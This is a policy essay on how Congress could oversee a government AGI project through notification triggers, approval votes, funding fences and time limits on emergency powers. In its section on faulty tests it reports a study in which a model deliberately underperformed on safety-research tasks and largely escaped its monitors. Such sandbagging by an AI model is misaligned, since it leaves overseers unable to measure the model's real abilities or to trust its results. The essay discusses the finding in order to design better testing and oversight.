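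This repair works less well for an AGI project, because a model can come into use without any clear authorization. One team might try it on Monday, and half the laboratory might depend on it by Friday, without anyone signing anything. The law would have to require a named official to sign an authorizing order before a large training run or before a model gets new access. The computers could enforce much of this by blocking any job that has no order attached.

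Unexpected capabilities need a different trigger because nobody authorizes them in advance. The FRONTIER Act's standard is more useful here. The notification clock should start when any member of the technical staff has facts that support a reasonable belief that a model has such a capability, regardless of what managers have concluded.

### When the tests are wrong

A capability trigger depends on a test that measures the capability accurately. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some safety work without the model disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on making AI more capable. The company's monitors mostly failed to detect the difference, which was essentially absent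 in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These weren't tests for dangerous abilities, so they don't prove that the model would hide one. But a model that scores 10 when it could score 16 looks more than a third weaker than it is, and a notification trigger set at 15 would never go off. The comparison with Sol also suggests that a test can work on one generation of models and fail on the next without anyone noticing.

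The project should test the model on the same task described in several ways and report the highest score, and it should also have to report any large gap between the scores. Testers should give the model as much computing power as it could get in real use. If the project skips a required test or can't interpret the result, the law should treat the model as having the ability. That would produce some false alarms, but it would remove the project's incentive to avoid finding out what the model can do. The project's own evaluators would do most of this testing, so cleared technical staff who work for Congress should be able to repeat it.

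People can also defeat a threshold by moving it. Anthropic's policy in 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead, and officials running an AGI project could repeatedly make the same argument about China. Officials who see a model approaching a threshold may sincerely decide that they set it in the wrong place. Sometimes they will be right, because early thresholds will be guesses.

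The project should therefore be free to lower a reporting threshold at any time, but should have to wait before raising one. The military's cyber rules have a weak version of this requirement. The defense secretary writes the reporting procedures and must tell the defense committees 14 days before changing them. A 60-day wait would be better for the project, with the old threshold in force until the wait ends. The committees would then learn about any crossing of the old threshold along with the proposed change.

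### Too many notices

Committees may stop reading notices if they receive too many. A project that used thousands of AI agents could change their permissions hundreds of times a day, and a separate notice for each change would make the few important ones hard to find. Agencies may even prefer to send too many, because an official can later point out that the committee was told.

The 48-hour cyber rule limits the number of notices by having officials rate the risk before they report, but that returns control to the people Congress is checking. A better method is to record everything and interrupt members rarely. Routine changes would go into a searchable log for committee staff, with a monthly summary. A separate notice would be required only when a model got a kind of access that no earlier notice had described, or when staff reported a listed ability or an incident.

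The most urgent messages need a faster channel. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to rush warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delivery time for critical intelligence from nine and a half hours to less than one. The goal in regular exercises is to deliver a message in under ten minutes. The technology to notify the committees at the same time as the president has therefore existed for decades.

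### Questions, and silence

A written notice is easy to make vague or misleading. Malik and colleagues would let the oversight body question, in closed session, the technical staff who carried out the review. They argue that keeping a false account consistent through repeated questioning is harder than writing a false document, especially when members can ask what a reviewer examined and who approved the result. They know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight. It seems more plausible for AI than for most secrets, because oversight staff could check each answer against the project's logs of what the evaluators ran.

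Oversight also requires patient inspection, which legislators tend to avoid. A dated notice narrows the job to questioning a few people about one event. The committee should be able to interview staff without their supervisors present and to speak to anyone who disagreed with the reported result.

Officials may still fail to send a required notice. Malik and colleagues would have a missed notice trigger a separate duty to report, but the same officials could ignore that too. A signed monthly statement, in which the project's director either lists the reportable events or declares that there were none, would be harder to avoid. If it didn't arrive, the committees would know at once that something was wrong, even if they knew nothing else about the project. If it was false, the director would have signed a lie, and it is already a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a document that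 the law requires for Congress. A missing statement could automatically cut off funding, just as agencies already may not fund covert action without a finding.

### A model clause

The numbers below are judgments, and Congress should expect to revise them after a year of use. In plain words, the duty could read:

1. The director must notify all members of both oversight committees, at the same time and in writing, 14 days before training any model with more than twice the effective compute of the largest one already reported. The director must also notify them 7 days before anyone first uses a new model inside the project.
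2. The director must notify them within 72 hours after any employee or contractor has facts that support a reasonable belief that a model has a listed ability, that someone has stolen or altered its weights, or that it has escaped control or deceived its supervisors. The clock runs whether or not anyone has made a formal finding.
3. The same 72 hours apply after an official authorizes a new kind of access for a model, more computing power for a single task than the last notice described, or a change in who may use the model.
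4. If lives or control of a model are in immediate danger, or if anyone suspends a safety rule, the committees must hear at the same moment as the president.
5. Every 72-hour deadline becomes 24 hours once AI makes the project's research three times as fast as people could do it alone.
6. The project must test every model for each listed ability at least monthly and after every major change. If it misses a test or can't interpret the result, it must report the model as having the ability.
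7. The project may lower a reporting threshold at any time. It may raise one only 60 days after telling the committees why, and the old threshold applies until then.
8. Each notice must describe what happened, the tests and computing power used, the highest score and the range of uncertainty, the model's current access, the safety board's vote, any dissent, and what the project will do next.
9. If either committee asks, the people who ran the tests must answer its questions in closed session within 7 days, without their supervisors present.
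10. On the first day of each month the director must sign a statement listing every reportable event or declaring that there were none. If it doesn't arrive within 72 hours, the project may not spend money on new training or wider use of its models until it does.
11. A president who claims a constitutional right to withhold a notice must tell both committees, within the same deadline, that the notice exists and why it is being withheld.

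## Requiring approval for particular decisions

Officials who have given Congress every required notice can still ignore its objections. To stop the project from doing something, Congress needs a vote with legal force. For about fifty years, the legislative veto gave it a quick way to hold one. A law would grant the executive branch a power and let one chamber, both chambers, or even a single committee cancel a particular use of it without involving the president. The practice began in 1932, when President Herbert Hoover wanted authority to reorganize the government and offered Congress a veto over the plans in return. By the early 1980s, hundreds of statutes contained a legislative veto.

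### INS v. Chadha

Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States in 1966 on a student visa and stayed after it expired in 1972. The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) tried to deport him. An immigration judge suspended the deportation after finding that he had good moral character and would face extreme hardship if deported. Immigration law let either chamber of Congress overturn a suspension, and the House did so for Chadha and five other people. Chadha went to court, where the INS agreed with him that the House's power was unconstitutional.

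Chadha won his Supreme Court case, *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* (1983), by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for six justices, reasoned that Congress makes law whenever it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislative branch. The House resolution had done this, since Chadha could have stayed in the country without it. To make law, both chambers must approve a measure (bicameralism) and then send it to the president to sign or veto (presentment). The House had skipped both steps. Two weeks later the Court also rejected a legislative veto that required the approval of both chambers but not the president's.

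Justice Byron White dissented because he thought the ruling left Congress "a Hobson's choice", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). Congress could keep a power and try to write a law detailed enough for every future case, or it could delegate the power and lose control of it. White also noted that agencies issue rules with the force of law without a vote in either chamber, so he saw no reason to hold a congressional check on those rules to a stricter standard.

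White's practical objection applies particularly well to AGI, because nobody can list in a statute everything a future model will be able to do. But White dissented, and a law for the project has to comply with the majority's ruling.

### What the ruling forbids

A joint committee on AGI could not have a veto over the project, even if the president signed the law creating it. Congress can't avoid this limit by calling the committee something else. In 1986 it transferred two Washington airports to a new regional authority and gave nine members of Congress, sitting "in their individual capacities", power to reject the authority's decisions. The Supreme Court struck down that power in 1991.

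Congress then limited the board to recommendations. If the airport authority refused one, it had to report to Congress and wait up to 60 days. A federal appeals court rejected this version too, largely because Congress's agents could choose when to start the delay.

Two other appeals courts have upheld a different kind of delay, in which a government contract normally goes on hold while the Comptroller General, an official of the legislative branch, reviews a complaint from a company that lost the bid. The company starts the delay, the law limits its length, and the agency can override it in urgent cases. The Supreme Court hasn't decided where the line falls between constitutional and unconstitutional delays. A cautious drafter would make every waiting period start automatically with the project's report. If Congress also wanted a pause for disputed cases, it could let a dissenting member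 of the safety board start a short one and let the president end it with written reasons.

An unconstitutional veto clause could leave Congress worse off than it would be without one. Courts usually strike out the veto and keep the rest of the law, so the president would keep the power without the restriction Congress attached to it. The airport law protected against this. If a court stopped the review board from acting, the airport authority couldn't take any decision that required the board's review. An AGI law should include the same protection for each of its checks.

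One chamber can still act alone in the four cases that the Constitution names: impeachment by the House, and impeachment trials, appointments and treaties in the Senate. Appointments matter most here, because the Senate could refuse to confirm the project's director or a member of its safety board, and the president couldn't veto the refusal. Congress could adopt only the hiring part of Forethought's suggestion that the legislature approve the hiring and firing of top officials, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1926 that Congress can't require the Senate's consent to fire an executive officer.

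### Why agencies still ask committees for permission

Congress has kept writing legislative vetoes into law despite the Chadha ruling. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* counted more than 400 new ones, which usually give the veto to committees, and a later survey found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013. A few give it to whole chambers. The War Powers Resolution still has a procedure that bypasses the president, and in September 2026 the Senate rejected a resolution under that procedure on the Iran war by 49 votes to 50, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026).

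Agencies often obey committee vetoes that no court would enforce, because they have to ask the same committees for money the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005) describes how agencies commonly ask for a committee's approval before they move money from one purpose to another within an appropriation.

An administration that ignores a committee veto might lose the flexibility that came with it. In 1984 President Reagan announced that his administration would ignore committee vetoes in a spending law that covered NASA. The House Appropriations Committee answered that it would remove the vetoes, but also NASA's freedom to exceed its spending limits. NASA's administrator then wrote to the committee promising not to exceed the limits without its approval, because the agency preferred an unenforceable promise to a strict law.

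The AGI project would have less reason to make such a deal, because its directors might not expect to need the committee's goodwill in five years. Members of the foreign affairs committees can also put an informal hold on an arms sale, and the State Department has generally respected these holds, though no law requires it to. But according to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What’s Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*, the Trump administration overrode congressional holds twice in 2025. The project's law could include committee approval for minor matters such as shifting funds, but it shouldn't rely on that for anything dangerous.

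### Disapproval and approval

The lawful replacement for a legislative veto is a joint resolution, which passes both chambers and goes to the president like a bill. Under a disapproval rule, the president may act unless Congress passes a resolution against the action, while under an approval rule, the president may not act until Congress passes one in favor.

A president will normally veto a resolution of disapproval, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that means 67 of 100 senators and 290 of 435 representatives, so the president wins with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives. Under an approval rule, the president needs a majority in both chambers.

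| Rule | Votes needed to stop the president | If Congress doesn't vote |
|---|---|---|
| One-chamber veto (unconstitutional) | 51 senators *or* 218 representatives | The action goes ahead |
| Two-chamber veto (unconstitutional) | 51 senators *and* 218 representatives | The action goes ahead |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | 67 senators *and* 290 representatives | The action goes ahead |
| Joint resolution of approval | 51 senators *or* 218 representatives | The action can't happen |

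The table is based on the assumption that the vice president would break a tie in the president's favor. Requiring approval therefore lets a majority of either chamber block a decision, as it could under the old one-chamber veto, and unlike that veto, it is constitutional. The drawback is that the president also loses if Congress is merely slow.

### Arms sales

Arms sales are the best test of a disapproval rule. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress 30 days before completing a large sale, or 15 days if the buyer is a close ally. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes the procedure and its results.

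From 1974 Congress could stop an arms sale by concurrent resolution, which passes both chambers but doesn't go to the president. In 1981 the House voted 301 to 111 against selling radar planes to Saudi Arabia, but the Senate let the sale proceed by 52 votes to 48. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law in February 1986 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Two months later Reagan proposed to sell Saudi Arabia several kinds of missile. The Senate voted 73 to 22 against the sale and the House 356 to 62. Under the old rule those votes would have stopped the sale. Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the most controversial item, the shoulder-fired Stinger. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the two-thirds required, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead.

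No disapproval resolution has permanently stopped an arms sale. By December 2024, members of Congress had introduced 127 joint resolutions of disapproval, according to a Congressional Research Service fact sheet, and only one had become law. The 1985 law led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan until at least early 1986.

In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to push through 22 arms transfers, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22. The House passed three of them, Trump vetoed those, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. More recent attempts have failed earlier in the process. In April 2026 the Senate voted 40 to 59 and 36 to 63 against taking up two resolutions on bulldozers and bombs for Israel, according to Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026).

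The emergency exception has also weakened the waiting period, which the president can skip by declaring an emergency and explaining why. Administrations of both parties have done so repeatedly since 2019, including for several Middle Eastern countries in March 2026. Another waiver followed in May, for sales worth $8.6 billion, according to ARY News' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion*.

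The rule has also affected arms sales that Congress didn't block. Reagan gave up the Stingers, and in 1981 he won over the Senate partly by making written commitments, later put into law by Congress, about the radar planes. Presidents have probably held back other sales because they expected a fight. For the AGI project, a disapproval rule would help members bargain over details such as how many people could use a model, but it wouldn't stop a president determined to go ahead.

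### Nuclear agreements and federal regulations

Agreements to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries come under both rules. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets conditions that an agreement should meet, such as international inspections. An agreement that meets them all takes effect after a review period unless Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, and Congress appears never to have stopped one that way. If the president wants to waive a condition, both chambers must approve.

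India needed such a waiver because it refused inspections of its military nuclear sites. President George W. Bush announced the plan in 2005, and Congress helped write the terms over the next three years. It passed a law setting terms for the deal in 2006 and approved the final agreement in October 2008, by 298 to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. In 1985, Congress approved an agreement with China but attached conditions that no president certified had been met until Bill Clinton did in 1998, a much longer delay than any disapproval resolution has caused.

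Nearly all the federal regulations that Congress has canceled under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 came from a previous administration of the other party, and the new president was glad to sign the disapproval resolutions. Congress overturned 20 regulations this way through 2024 and well over a dozen more in 2025. Presidents Obama and Biden vetoed more than a dozen resolutions against their own agencies' rules, and Congress overrode none of the vetoes. A similar procedure for AGI could help a new president and Congress undo a predecessor's decision, but a decision about an AI model might be impossible to reverse by then.

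### Making sure a vote happens

A committee can block a resolution by never acting on it, and in the Senate 41 members can usually prevent a vote by refusing to end debate (a filibuster). Expedited procedures remove both obstacles. For arms sales, any senator who supports the resolution can move to take it out of committee after ten days, or five for government sales to close allies. The law limits debate on the resolution to ten hours, so a simple majority can pass it. The Congressional Review Act lets 30 senators petition to force a resolution overturning a regulation out of committee.

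The House has no equivalent for arms sales. If its Foreign Affairs Committee doesn't report a resolution, members can't use the arms sales law to force a vote. An AGI law should let a quarter of the members of either chamber discharge a resolution from committee.

A chamber can get around even a well-written procedure, because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. In March 2025 the House majority avoided a vote on the emergency behind new tariffs by declaring that the remaining days of the session wouldn't count as calendar days for the deadlines in the National Emergencies Act. Using the same tactic to avoid an approval vote would leave the project without permission to act, so the president's allies would have a reason to hold the vote. An approval rule is therefore less vulnerable to this tactic than a disapproval rule with identical procedures.

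Supporters of the project also need protection from delay. Suppose 55 senators and 230 representatives want to approve a training run, but one committee chair opposes it. Without a forced vote, the chair could block the run by doing nothing, which would effectively be the kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids. The law should guarantee a vote in each chamber within 15 days of the request.

### Waiting periods

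The Court in *Chadha* cited report-and-wait provisions with approval, so a fixed waiting period is legally the safest tool. Congress can decide how to count the days and what the agency may do in the meantime. For example, it could let the project prepare data and computers during the wait but not begin the training run.

The 14 days of notice before a large training run are too few for Congress to pass a law over the president's objection. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Even if both chambers voted on the third day, which would be extraordinarily fast, the president could hold the bill until the run was about to start, and Congress could vote to override a veto only after that. Members could still use the two weeks to ask questions and object.

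Congress could have the waiting period extend automatically whenever both chambers pass a disapproval resolution. One existing law does this, extending the wait while the president considers the resolution and Congress considers an override. The Supreme Court has never ruled on such an extension, which is open to challenge because it changes the executive's legal position without a presidential signature. It has a fair chance of surviving, because its only purpose is to let the normal lawmaking process finish. But if a court struck it down during a dispute, the training run could start the same day. Requiring congressional approval for the largest runs avoids this risk.

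### Expiry dates and funding fences

A sunset is a date on which a legal power ends unless Congress renews it, so it works like a required approval on a schedule. Sunsets sometimes end powers that presidents want. In March 2020, a surveillance authority from the 2001 Patriot Act, which the government had used to collect business records, lapsed because the House and Senate couldn't agree on how to renew it. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. A two-year sunset would also suit the law that authorizes the project, because every newly elected House would then have to vote on it.

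A funding fence withholds money until a condition is met. Congress approved $1.5 billion for 21 MX missiles, large nuclear weapons that Reagan wanted, but barred the Pentagon from spending the money until both chambers had voted again. Both released it in March 1985, though the first of the House's two votes passed by only 219 to 213. Reagan needed a majority in each chamber, whereas sustaining a veto would have taken only a little more than a third of the votes in one. Fences can also enforce a demand for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 withheld a quarter of the defense secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon gave Congress unedited videos of its attacks on suspected drug boats.

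A project can get around a funding fence by using money from elsewhere. In 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and other intelligence agencies from spending money to support rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff instead raised money from Saudi Arabia and private donors, and added profits from secret arms sales to Iran. During the government shutdown of October 2025, the Pentagon accepted a private gift of $130 million toward military pay. Wealthy AI companies could lend the project computers without charging the government.

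A fence for the AGI project should therefore cover more than appropriated funds. It should bar officials from directing, accepting or using any computing power, staff or model for an unapproved purpose, whoever pays for it. The law could also make it a crime for a company to knowingly do such work. Congress has clear power to regulate companies, and a company's lawyers may be more cautious than a president's lawyers.

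### Voting on a secret

A senator who publicly introduced a resolution against training a particular model would reveal that the project was about to train it. To help prevent this, a resolution could disapprove "the action described in notice 14", with the notice itself in a secure room where every member could read it. Several resolutions opposing arms sales in the 1970s similarly identified a sale by the number of the president's notice to Congress.

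Congress can put the details of an approval in a classified annex. The annual intelligence bills already authorize spending in amounts listed in a secret schedule, which has legal force because the public law adopts it. Classified instructions in a committee's report don't bind an agency in the same way, though agencies usually follow them for the same reasons they respect committee vetoes. The text of any AGI approval should therefore refer expressly to the annex and forbid whatever the annex doesn't allow.

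Both chambers can debate in closed session and vote in public afterward. The House held a secret session in July 1983 on covert aid to the Nicaraguan rebels, and later that month voted publicly, 228 to 195, to cut off the aid. In March 2008 it met in secret to discuss a surveillance bill and publicly passed its version the next day. Neither vote required members to reveal what they had heard.

Public votes on neutrally worded authorities are better than fully secret votes, provided the wording is honest. A secret vote would protect more information, since a rival might learn something from even the date of a vote on a training run. But voters couldn't hold their representatives responsible for it, and it would be odd to use secret lawmaking to guard against secret abuses of power. The 1944 heading for the atomic bomb money, "expediting production", gave members no idea what the money was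 for. Something like "training AI models above the scale authorized in 2027" would reveal little about how the models work and still let every member know what kind of power they were voting on.

General rules need even less secrecy. A foreign government would learn almost nothing useful from a public law specifying whom the AI must obey or barring its use in domestic policing without a warrant. Any public vote would confirm that the project exists, as opponents may point out, but the government has acknowledged its nuclear weapons laboratories since 1945 and still protected most of their weapons designs. The requirement would be unworkable only for a president who wanted to conceal the whole project.

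### The commander in chief

A president could object that some of these votes are unconstitutional because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief of the armed forces. The objection is strong where Congress tries to control a particular battle, but much weaker against a vote on whether to build the AI at all. For example, a law requiring a vote before a commander could use the project's AI to stop an incoming missile attack would probably be both foolish and unconstitutional.

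The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and make rules for the armed forces, and it bars spending without an appropriation. Congress has used these powers to rule out entire kinds of weapon. From 1993 to 2003, a federal law barred the weapons laboratories from research that could lead to production of a new low-yield nuclear weapon.

In a similar conflict in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had seized steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. A clear statute would put the president in that position if the project trained a forbidden model. Without such a statute, the president could argue that Congress had consented by staying silent.

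Congress also controls funding. Even if the president has authority to use AI in war, nothing in the Constitution obliges Congress to pay for developing it. Executive branch lawyers answer that Congress can't use spending conditions to take over decisions that belong to the president. That argument is reasonable for conditions on individual operations, but it is hard to see how it would extend to the decision to build a new kind of weapon.

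Even if Congress wins the legal argument, it might not be able to enforce the requirement. In 2014 a spending law required the defense secretary to notify Congress 30 days before transferring any prisoner from Guantánamo Bay. President Obama's administration exchanged five Taliban prisoners for an American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without waiting. It argued that the delay would have endangered Bergdahl and interfered with the president's duties. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had broken the law and spent nearly $1 million without authority, but nobody faced charges.

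A president could use the same excuse of urgency with the AGI project, where much more would be at stake. Congress can make the excuse less plausible by leaving battlefield decisions alone and requiring votes only on matters that can wait. It can also impose legal duties on people other than the president. An engineer or company executive who faced prosecution for starting an unapproved training run might refuse an order to start one.

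### Matching the tool to the decision

| Decision | Tool | If Congress doesn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the project | Approval by law, ending after two years | It can't start, or it has to stop |
| Training below an authorized ceiling | 14-day wait and a fast disapproval vote | Training goes ahead |
| Training above the ceiling | Approval resolution with a guaranteed vote | No training above the ceiling |
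| First internal deployment of a model | 7-day wait | Use begins |
| Use in weapons | Rules in the annual defense law and a fence around any other use | Only uses under the existing rules |
| Domestic surveillance or policing | Approval by law and a fence that covers every agency | No use |
| Changing whom the model obeys | Approval resolution with no emergency waiver | The old instructions stay |
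| Giving weights to another agency or an ally | 30-day wait and a fast disapproval vote | The transfer goes ahead |

With the training ceiling, Congress would not have to vote on every model. The authorizing law might let the project use up to ten times the effective compute of the largest model at the time the law passed. Since the committees would get notice at each doubling, they would be notified of three runs before a vote became necessary. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that computing power for the largest models was growing four or five times a year and that better algorithms added about another threefold gain. At that pace the project would reach a tenfold ceiling in a little under a year, so the vote could often be part of the annual defense bill. If AI research sped up sharply, the project would reach the ceiling sooner and Congress would have to vote more often,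 which is probably appropriate.

For weapons, the annual law could authorize classes of use, such as defending ships against missiles, and set conditions for each. The Pentagon would report new systems within an authorized class but wouldn't need a new vote for each one. Congress would not fund uses outside the authorized classes. In wartime the president could ask for a new class and get a vote within days, and the defense bill would give members a regular chance to withdraw a class that had gone badly.

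The strongest argument against the approval votes is that Congress might deadlock while a rival country moved ahead. But with a guaranteed vote and no filibuster, the president would need only a simple majority in each chamber. A president who couldn't persuade 218 representatives and 50 senators to change whose orders a model follows should not be able to make that change.

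## Putting time limits on emergency powers

A foreign attack might leave no time for an approval vote. If missiles or a crippling cyberattack were on the way, the president might want to use the project's AI for something Congress had never approved, and would probably do so whatever the law said. A workable law would let the president act first, but the authority would expire on a fixed date unless Congress extended it. The War Powers Resolution has set this kind of limit on military force since 1973, though presidents have repeatedly found ways around it.

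### How the War Powers Resolution works

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto after he had bombed Cambodia without congressional approval. The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and must report in writing within 48 hours. Sixty days after the president sends that report, or should have sent it, the forces must stop fighting unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Congress can also order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, without the president's signature.

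Most lawyers think the *Chadha* ruling made that power to order a withdrawal unenforceable. Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, explains that Congress responded in 1983 by giving the Senate a fast procedure for joint resolutions, which the president can veto. The House got no such procedure, so its members can force votes only on concurrent resolutions. As a result, the two chambers often vote on different measures about the same war.

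### Keeping the clock from running

Presidents have usually informed Congress rather than consulted it. In April 1986 Reagan briefed congressional leaders on the bombing of Libya when some of the planes were already in the air.

The reports have been just as unhelpful. The 60-day clock starts only with a report that forces have entered hostilities, not with other reports, such as one on sending combat-equipped troops to a foreign country. By 2017 presidents had filed 168 reports. Only one, Gerald Ford's on the 1975 rescue of the merchant ship *Mayaguez*, cited the hostilities clause, and the fighting was over when he sent it. Other presidents wrote that they were reporting "consistent with" the Resolution, without stating which type of report it was. Congress can declare by law that the clock has started, as it did in 1983 for the Marines in Lebanon, but that law also authorized them to stay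 for 18 months.

The boldest reading of the law came during the seven-month NATO air campaign in Libya, which Barack Obama joined in 2011. Officials considered a brief pause to restart the clock, according to the conservative site Liberty Nation. The administration instead told Congress that its forces weren't in "hostilities" as the Resolution used the word, because there were no American troops on the ground and no exchanges of fire with the enemy. American drones were still firing missiles at the time. The Pentagon's chief lawyer and the acting head of the Justice Department office that advises presidents both disagreed with this reading, but Obama followed other lawyers. On one day in June, the House voted 295 to 123 against authorizing the campaign and 238 to 180 against a bill to limit its funding.

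Presidents have also used spending laws as an excuse for exceeding the time limit. When the Kosovo air war of 1999 ran to 78 days, the Clinton administration argued that Congress had authorized it by paying for it, although under the Resolution a spending law counts as authorization only if it expressly authorizes the fighting.

Congress passed joint resolutions to end American support for Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen in 2019 and to bar further attacks on Iran in 2020. Trump vetoed both, and the Senate failed to override either veto. Judges have mostly declined to intervene. They dismissed lawsuits by members of Congress over Kosovo and Libya, reasoning that the members had no personal injury for a court to remedy.

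### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Trump notified Congress on March 2, which, as Dawn explains, set a deadline of May 1. On March 4 the Senate rejected a resolution to restrain him, 47 to 53, according to JURIST's *US Senate rejects war powers resolution on Iran* (2026). The Senate rejected others 47 to 52 on April 15 and 47 to 50 on April 30. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026) reported that the approaching deadline had little effect on Senate Republicans.

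On May 1 Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities with Iran "have terminated", because the two sides hadn't exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7. The Navy was still blockading Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already suggested to senators that a ceasefire could "pause or stop" the 60-day clock (Axios, *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"*, 2026). Both chambers were in recess that day, so the deadline passed without a vote or a withdrawal (Washington Examiner, *Trump tells Congress on 60th day of Iran conflict*, 2026). Six days later American aircraft struck an Iranian port and a coastal city, and an official said this didn't restart the war.

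Votes shifted after the 60 days ended. On May 19 the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take a joint resolution out of committee. House leaders postponed a vote that they seemed likely to lose, but on June 3 the House passed a concurrent resolution by 215 to 208. The Senate followed on June 23 by 50 to 48, with two Republicans absent. It was the first concurrent resolution of this kind to pass both chambers. The White House dismissed it as having no force of law (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*).

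The majority lasted one day. Trump berated Republican senators at a private lunch on June 24, and that night the Senate defeated a similar resolution 50 to 47. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Senate Sides with Trump in Fresh Vote on Iran War Powers* names two Republicans, Rand Paul and Bill Cassidy, who changed sides.

American strikes resumed on July 7. In *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026), Zengerle reports that the administration regarded this as opening a new 60-day window. Lawyers call this "salami-slicing", and Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (2026) says that administrations of both parties have relied on it. On July 23 the House voted 214 to 208 to halt the war, but the Senate blocked a similar measure 49 to 47. The new window ran out in early September. On September 24 the war was continuing and the Senate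 was preparing for another vote, according to PBS News' *Senate to vote on war powers resolution to halt military action* (2026).

Trump's letter on the sixtieth day admitted that hostilities had begun on February 28, which earlier presidents had avoided doing. One speaker argued that a court could rely on that admission without having to define "hostilities," according to Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*, a summary of a May discussion for congressional staff. The speakers thought service members would have the strongest case.

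### Whether the Resolution works better than its record suggests

Counting failed votes may understate the Resolution's effect. Just Security cites a review of the public 48-hour reports. Nearly 40 of them described a response to a threat, a rescue or the protection of Americans, and 30 of those operations ended within two days. Presidents also went to Congress before the ground wars in Iraq in 1991 and 2003. In 2013 Obama asked for a vote on bombing Syria, then dropped the plan when Russia offered a deal and defeat in Congress looked likely.

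Resolutions that don't bind a president can still have consequences. Anderson points out that the coalition behind the Yemen resolution later got limits on American involvement into the annual defense laws, which Trump signed. Government lawyers defend the president's power to use force by arguing that Congress has long acquiesced in it, and a majority vote against a war weakens that argument. Senator Tim Kaine, who forced many of the Iran votes, says even failed resolutions can influence the White House (Breaking Defense, 2026). Trump complained in June that a resolution was undermining his negotiations with Iran. He could also have ignored the May deadline if he thought it meaningless, but he declared the hostilities over.

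This is a fair case for the Resolution in public wars. But rescues are short, and Trump went back to bombing two weeks after both chambers told him to stop. The pressure on Republicans in 2026 also came from effects of the war that voters could see. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *House votes to limit Trump on Iran* (2026) reported in July that 18 American service members had died, that energy prices had spiked and that nearly 70% of people in one poll thought the war wasn't worth fighting. A secret use of the project's AI might have no effects that voters could see. The project's law therefore has to end the authority automatically, without relying on political pressure.

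### The National Emergencies Act

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and use more than 100 special powers in other laws. The Act doesn't define an emergency. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a published notice. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the hostages in Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. The Act requires Congress to consider ending each emergency every six months, but Congress didn't do so until 2019.

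In 2019 Congress gave Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, less than the $5.7 billion he wanted. He signed the spending law on February 15 and declared an emergency the same day, which gave him access to $3.6 billion meant for military construction. Congress voted to end the emergency, 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed that resolution and a second one in the autumn. Joe Biden ended the emergency on his first day in office, almost two years after it began, but the barriers contractors had built by then stayed up.

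Congress has ended one national emergency by law, the COVID-19 emergency, in April 2023. Biden signed the resolution a month before he had planned to end the emergency himself.

### What a better deadline needs

Emergency powers should expire unless Congress votes to extend them. The War Powers Resolution is supposed to end fighting this way, whereas the National Emergencies Act lets the president carry on if Congress does nothing. Even automatic expiry fails if the president decides whether it applies, so the project's time limit should start with an event that computers record, such as a model first getting access that nobody had approved. The limit should count total days of use, so that pausing or renaming the operation can't restart it.

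Funding should stop on the deadline without another vote. A president can fight for months on money and weapons that Congress provided earlier, so refusing new money takes effect late. Hegseth told lawmakers in July that the Iran war would cost about $37.5 billion by the end of September, while Congress was still debating a $73 billion package to pay for it. Just Security recommends two bills from 2021, the National Security Powers Act in the Senate and the National Security Reform and Accountability Act in the House. Both would define "hostilities" and, by default, cut off funds automatically after 20 days. A separate law, the Anti-Deficiency Act, already prohibits officials from spending money that Congress hasn't provided.

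The law also has to guarantee a vote in both chambers, even during a recess. If Congress is away, the president should have to call it back when the emergency begins. The Constitution already lets presidents do this.

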